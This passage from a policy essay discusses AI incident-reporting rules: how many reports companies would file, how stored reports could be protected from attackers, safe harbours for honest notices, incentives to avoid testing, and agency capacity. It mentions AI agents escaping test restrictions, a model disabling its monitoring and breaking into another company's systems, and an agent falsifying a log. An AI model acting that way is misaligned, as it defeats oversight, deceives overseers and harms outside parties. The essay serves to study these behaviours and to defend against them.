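Paragraph (c) is the most likely to produce too many reports. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to design their security assuming that agents will "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses. If companies filed a separate report for every restriction bypassed in every test, a few of them could overwhelm four analysts.

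The clause reduces the number of reports by moving failed attempts into monthly summaries and excluding results that a test was meant to produce. If there were still too many, the agency could let companies group bypasses that had the same cause and affected nobody outside the company. Arnold and Llerena also suggest aggregated reports. A company that found the same faulty setting in 300 test environments would file one report with a count of 300, which is more informative than 300 separate reports.

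The design of the reporting form matters too. In November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, updated its incident form to cut duplicate questions, improve accuracy and help analysts prioritise (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). An AI form could similarly ask whether the event is still going on, whether it reached anyone outside the company, and whether other developers might have the same weakness. The answers would let an analyst sort most notices in minutes.

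If these measures fail, the agency should be able to raise the threshold for a particular kind of event by regulation, after publishing the numbers that justify the change. The agency can drop an item that has proved useless more easily than it can discover that an unlisted one matters.

### Could the reports help attackers?

A collection of reports on how agents escape and which safeguards fail would be very useful to a hostile government or a criminal group. The agency holding it could become a target for the kind of hacking the reports describe. Public-records exemptions, such as the one in SB 53, prevent journalists from obtaining the reports by request but don't protect them from theft.

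The best protection is to send less information. Under the sample clause, the notice needs no technical description of the flaw. The full report has to explain the cause, but the law could let a developer store working attack code and similar material on its own secure systems, where officials could inspect it. Officials rarely need a copy of the code to decide whether a developer has fixed the problem.

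Too much secrecy would also be harmful. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn the public and vulnerable companies, since the same software flaw can affect many organisations. They also point out that outside experts asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face intrusion, which they could do only because OpenAI had made some of the facts public. An agency could publish a warning about the flaw at once and a fuller account after companies had fixed it. Cybersecurity agencies already label documents by who may share them, and AI incident reports could use the same labels.

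### Would companies be giving evidence against themselves?

A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that California's complaint used one of OpenAI's own reports. Under American law, a company has no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, although its employees do.

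IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from another think tank, recommends a safe harbour that protects companies from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage candid, early reports. A safe harbour that protected the conduct being reported would be bad for the public, because a company could carelessly let an agent destroy a hospital's records, report it within 72 hours and owe the hospital nothing.

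A safe harbour that protects only the report is much easier to defend. The state could not use a timely and honest notice as evidence against the company, but it could still use logs, emails and witnesses, and a hospital could still sue. The company would lose the protection if it reported late without good reason, left out facts it knew, or lied. The sample clause gives only partial protection, because a notice that isn't an admission can still be used as evidence. A legislature that wanted candid reports should add this safe harbour, at least for the notice and the sections of the full report on causes.

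This would not entirely remove the risks of reporting. Investigators can use a report to work out where to look, even if they can't quote it in court, and customers may leave when they hear about it. The fifth test therefore also depends on giving developers more to lose by staying silent. For a voluntary scheme, IAPS suggests that developers pay money up front and gradually get it back for taking part in good faith. In a mandatory scheme, fines could have the same effect if they were large enough and inspectors had a reasonable chance of finding hidden incidents.

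Employees also need protection from losing their jobs for writing an honest notice or telling the agency that the company never sent one. Section 2 makes this more important, because one employee's knowledge can start the company's deadline. Without protection, a manager might prefer that nobody write anything down.

### Would companies test less?

A company that doesn't run difficult tests won't see its agents escape from them, so a reporting duty could reward companies for avoiding such tests. This incentive could be strong if journalists or officials compare companies by number of reports. Suppose Company X runs 10,000 hard tests in a year and files 40 reports, while Company Y runs 500 and files five. X has eight times as many reports, but its agents caused a reportable event in 0.4% of tests, compared with 1% at Y. An agency that publishes totals should also publish how much testing each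 company did.

The exclusion in section 1 also helps. A developer that tests whether a model will disable its monitoring doesn't have to report that the model did so, as long as the effects stay inside the test. If the model also breaks into another company's systems, the developer has to report that. Excusing the break-in to encourage testing would be wrong, because the other company never agreed to take part.

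These measures reduce the penalty for testing but don't require companies to test. To do that, the law needs to set minimum standards for risk assessments, as Arnold and Llerena propose, and have someone check that companies meet them. California's November recommendations would require independent testing at every stage of development. If legislators adopt them, a developer will have much less to gain from avoiding tests, since an outside tester could find the problem anyway.

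### Can the agency use what it receives?

California's Office of Emergency Services has a lot of experience with fires and earthquakes, but judging whether an agent's falsified log is a minor bug or a serious warning takes different skills. The federal government has more technical staff, but it is not fully prepared either. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The resulting report, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November, still listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

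A state can hire outside help, and Arnold and Llerena think independent auditors would be well placed to gather the facts after an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion. In September, Newsom signed a law setting up a system to certify independent organisations to examine AI models, but the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applying. If legislators expanded incident reporting in January, reports could start to arrive before California had certified anyone to investigate them. This would be easier to manage if legislators started with the pre-harm list and added the monthly summaries once the investigators were in place.

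States can also rely on each other and on the federal government. A single form for California, New York and Illinois would save companies work and let the three states share analysts. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to recognise a federal reporting standard substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, even one that doesn't send reports to California. This could spare developers from reporting twice. But if California recognised the process the White House is designing and didn't secure access to the reports, it would get less information about incidents than it does now.

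An agency also needs the power to act on a report, at a minimum by demanding more information, inspecting the developer's records and warning other companies. The shutdown power in California's recommendations would let it stop an ongoing incident, but a company that fears a shutdown order has another reason not to report. Legislators could limit that fear by allowing an order only when there is an immediate danger that the developer can't or won't contain. A developer that had reported the problem and already stopped the agents would then have little reason to expect an order.
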